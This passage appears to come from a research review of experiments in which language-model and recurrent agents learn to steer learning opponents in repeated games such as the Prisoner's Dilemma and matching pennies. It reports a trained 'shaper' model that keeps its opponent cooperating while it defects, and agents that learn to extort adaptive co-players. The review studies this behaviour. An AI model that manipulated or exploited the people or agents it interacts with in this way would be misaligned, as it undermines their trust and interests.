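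Each training trial has five episodes of 20 rounds. The ordinary learner updates its parameters after every episode. The shaper updates only at the end of the trial, to raise its total payoff over all 100 rounds. It can therefore learn that a move which lowers its payoff in the first episode can raise the total if the opponent has changed by the fifth. Both players' prompts contain the last round's moves, but only the shaper's also contains a count of how often each outcome has occurred in the trial.

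After training, each pair played 100 games. The table gives average points per round, with the result for two ordinary learners for comparison.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
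| Prisoner's Dilemma, shaper rewarded for cooperation | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The highest payoff in this Prisoner's Dilemma is 4, so the shaper defected almost every time while its opponent cooperated. The shaper cooperated often at first, then sharply reduced its cooperation, held it steady long enough to keep the opponent cooperating, and then slowly reduced it further. In matching pennies, one player wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. The shaper won nearly every round, although its opponent could have averaged 0 by choosing at random.

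Shaping can also help both players. In the stag hunt, each player gets 4 points for hunting a stag, but only if both do it, while hunting a hare is safer and earns fewer points. Nine in ten pairs of ordinary learners settled on hares, but every pair with a shaper learned to hunt stags. In the last game in the table, the researchers gave the shaper 6 points for mutual cooperation instead of 3, and it led its opponent to cooperate as well.

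The shaper had more information than its opponent, so Garcia Segura and colleagues checked whether this alone explained its success. They gave one of two ordinary learners a count of the outcomes in the current episode. The count gave that learner no advantage in the Prisoner's Dilemma or matching pennies. In chicken, the learner did better with one choice of action labels and worse with another, probably because the labels changed how the opponent played at the start.

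This control shows that a summary of recent play is not enough, but not which part of ShapeLLM matters, because the shaper's count also carried over between episodes and the shaper trained on the total for the whole trial. The shaper also succeeded against opponents that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, but the researchers trained a new shaper for each, so it remains unknown whether a shaper can steer an opponent it wasn't trained against.

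Both models generated only one token per move, and the researchers avoided chain-of-thought prompting because it works less well in small models. The shaper therefore did not work out during a game how its opponent would learn. Training had adjusted its parameters to favor moves that had steered opponents before. ShapeLLM shows that a language model can steer a learning opponent with almost no inference compute, but it does not show whether a model could devise such a strategy by reasoning longer.

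### Opponents that adapt within a game

Many language-model agents do not update their parameters between games, but they can still adapt to the record of earlier play in their prompt. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues studied this kind of adaptation in a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026). They used small recurrent networks, which read the history one step at a time, instead of language models.

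Each agent played half of its training games against another learning agent. In the other half, it faced a simple program that chose each move according to the last round's outcome, with probabilities drawn at random for each program. The agents did not know which kind of opponent they had, so they learned to infer this from the opponent's moves and adapt within the game.

This ability made the agents easy to exploit. When Weis and colleagues froze an adapting agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort it, which means steering it into cooperating on unfair terms. When two extorting agents then trained against each other, each one's attempts to steer the other led both to cooperate more.

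Agents that trained on the full mix of opponents also ended up cooperating. They defected instead if the researchers removed the simple programs from the mix or told the agents whom they were facing. An agent that knows its opponent from the start does not need to adapt during the game, so the other agent has less opportunity to influence it. Learning awareness therefore led to cooperation in this experiment only when the agents could also influence each other.

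One type of agent also did some computation before each move. Its network gave every possible action a probability p(a), then simulated 15 further rounds to estimate the payoff Q(a). The agent chose actions with probabilities proportional to

p(a) × exp(βQ(a))

with β set to 0.01. An action that earned 15 more points over the simulated rounds would become only about 16% more likely relative to the alternative. The simulations therefore changed each decision only slightly. Most of their effect probably built up over training, as the network learned from the slightly better moves and the agent then improved on those.

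Another type of agent ran no simulations and also learned to cooperate in the mixed training, so looking ahead before each move was not necessary for cooperation. It was less stable, though, when two extorting agents trained together. Weis and colleagues expect similar dynamics in large models because they also adapt to their context, but did not test any.

### Varying compute and testing learning awareness

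No known study both varies a language model's inference compute and measures the model's awareness that the other player learns. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026) has part of the design such a study would need. Its GPT-5.1 agents play repeated games of Avalon, in which some players secretly work against the rest, and they remember earlier games. An agent could therefore behave well in one game to gain trust in the next.

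The model reasoned longer at higher effort settings, averaging 7.5 seconds per decision at low, 37.5 at medium and 107 at high. But only 18 of the 188 games varied the effort setting, or about six per setting if evenly split, which is enough to detect only large effects. A change in behaviour also would not by itself show that an agent was considering how the others learn, because more reasoning could help it spot traitors without doing so.

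The beauty contest would allow a simpler experiment. A researcher could give one model the same record in two versions, one saying that the other players will repeat their numbers and one saying that they will adapt, and run both at low and high effort. The best answers to the two versions are 8.2 apart, but a model that ignores the difference would give the same number for both. If the gap between the model's answers were wider at high effort, extra compute would have helped it use what it knew about the others' learning. Showing several rounds without stating the rule would test whether the model notices that the others are learning.
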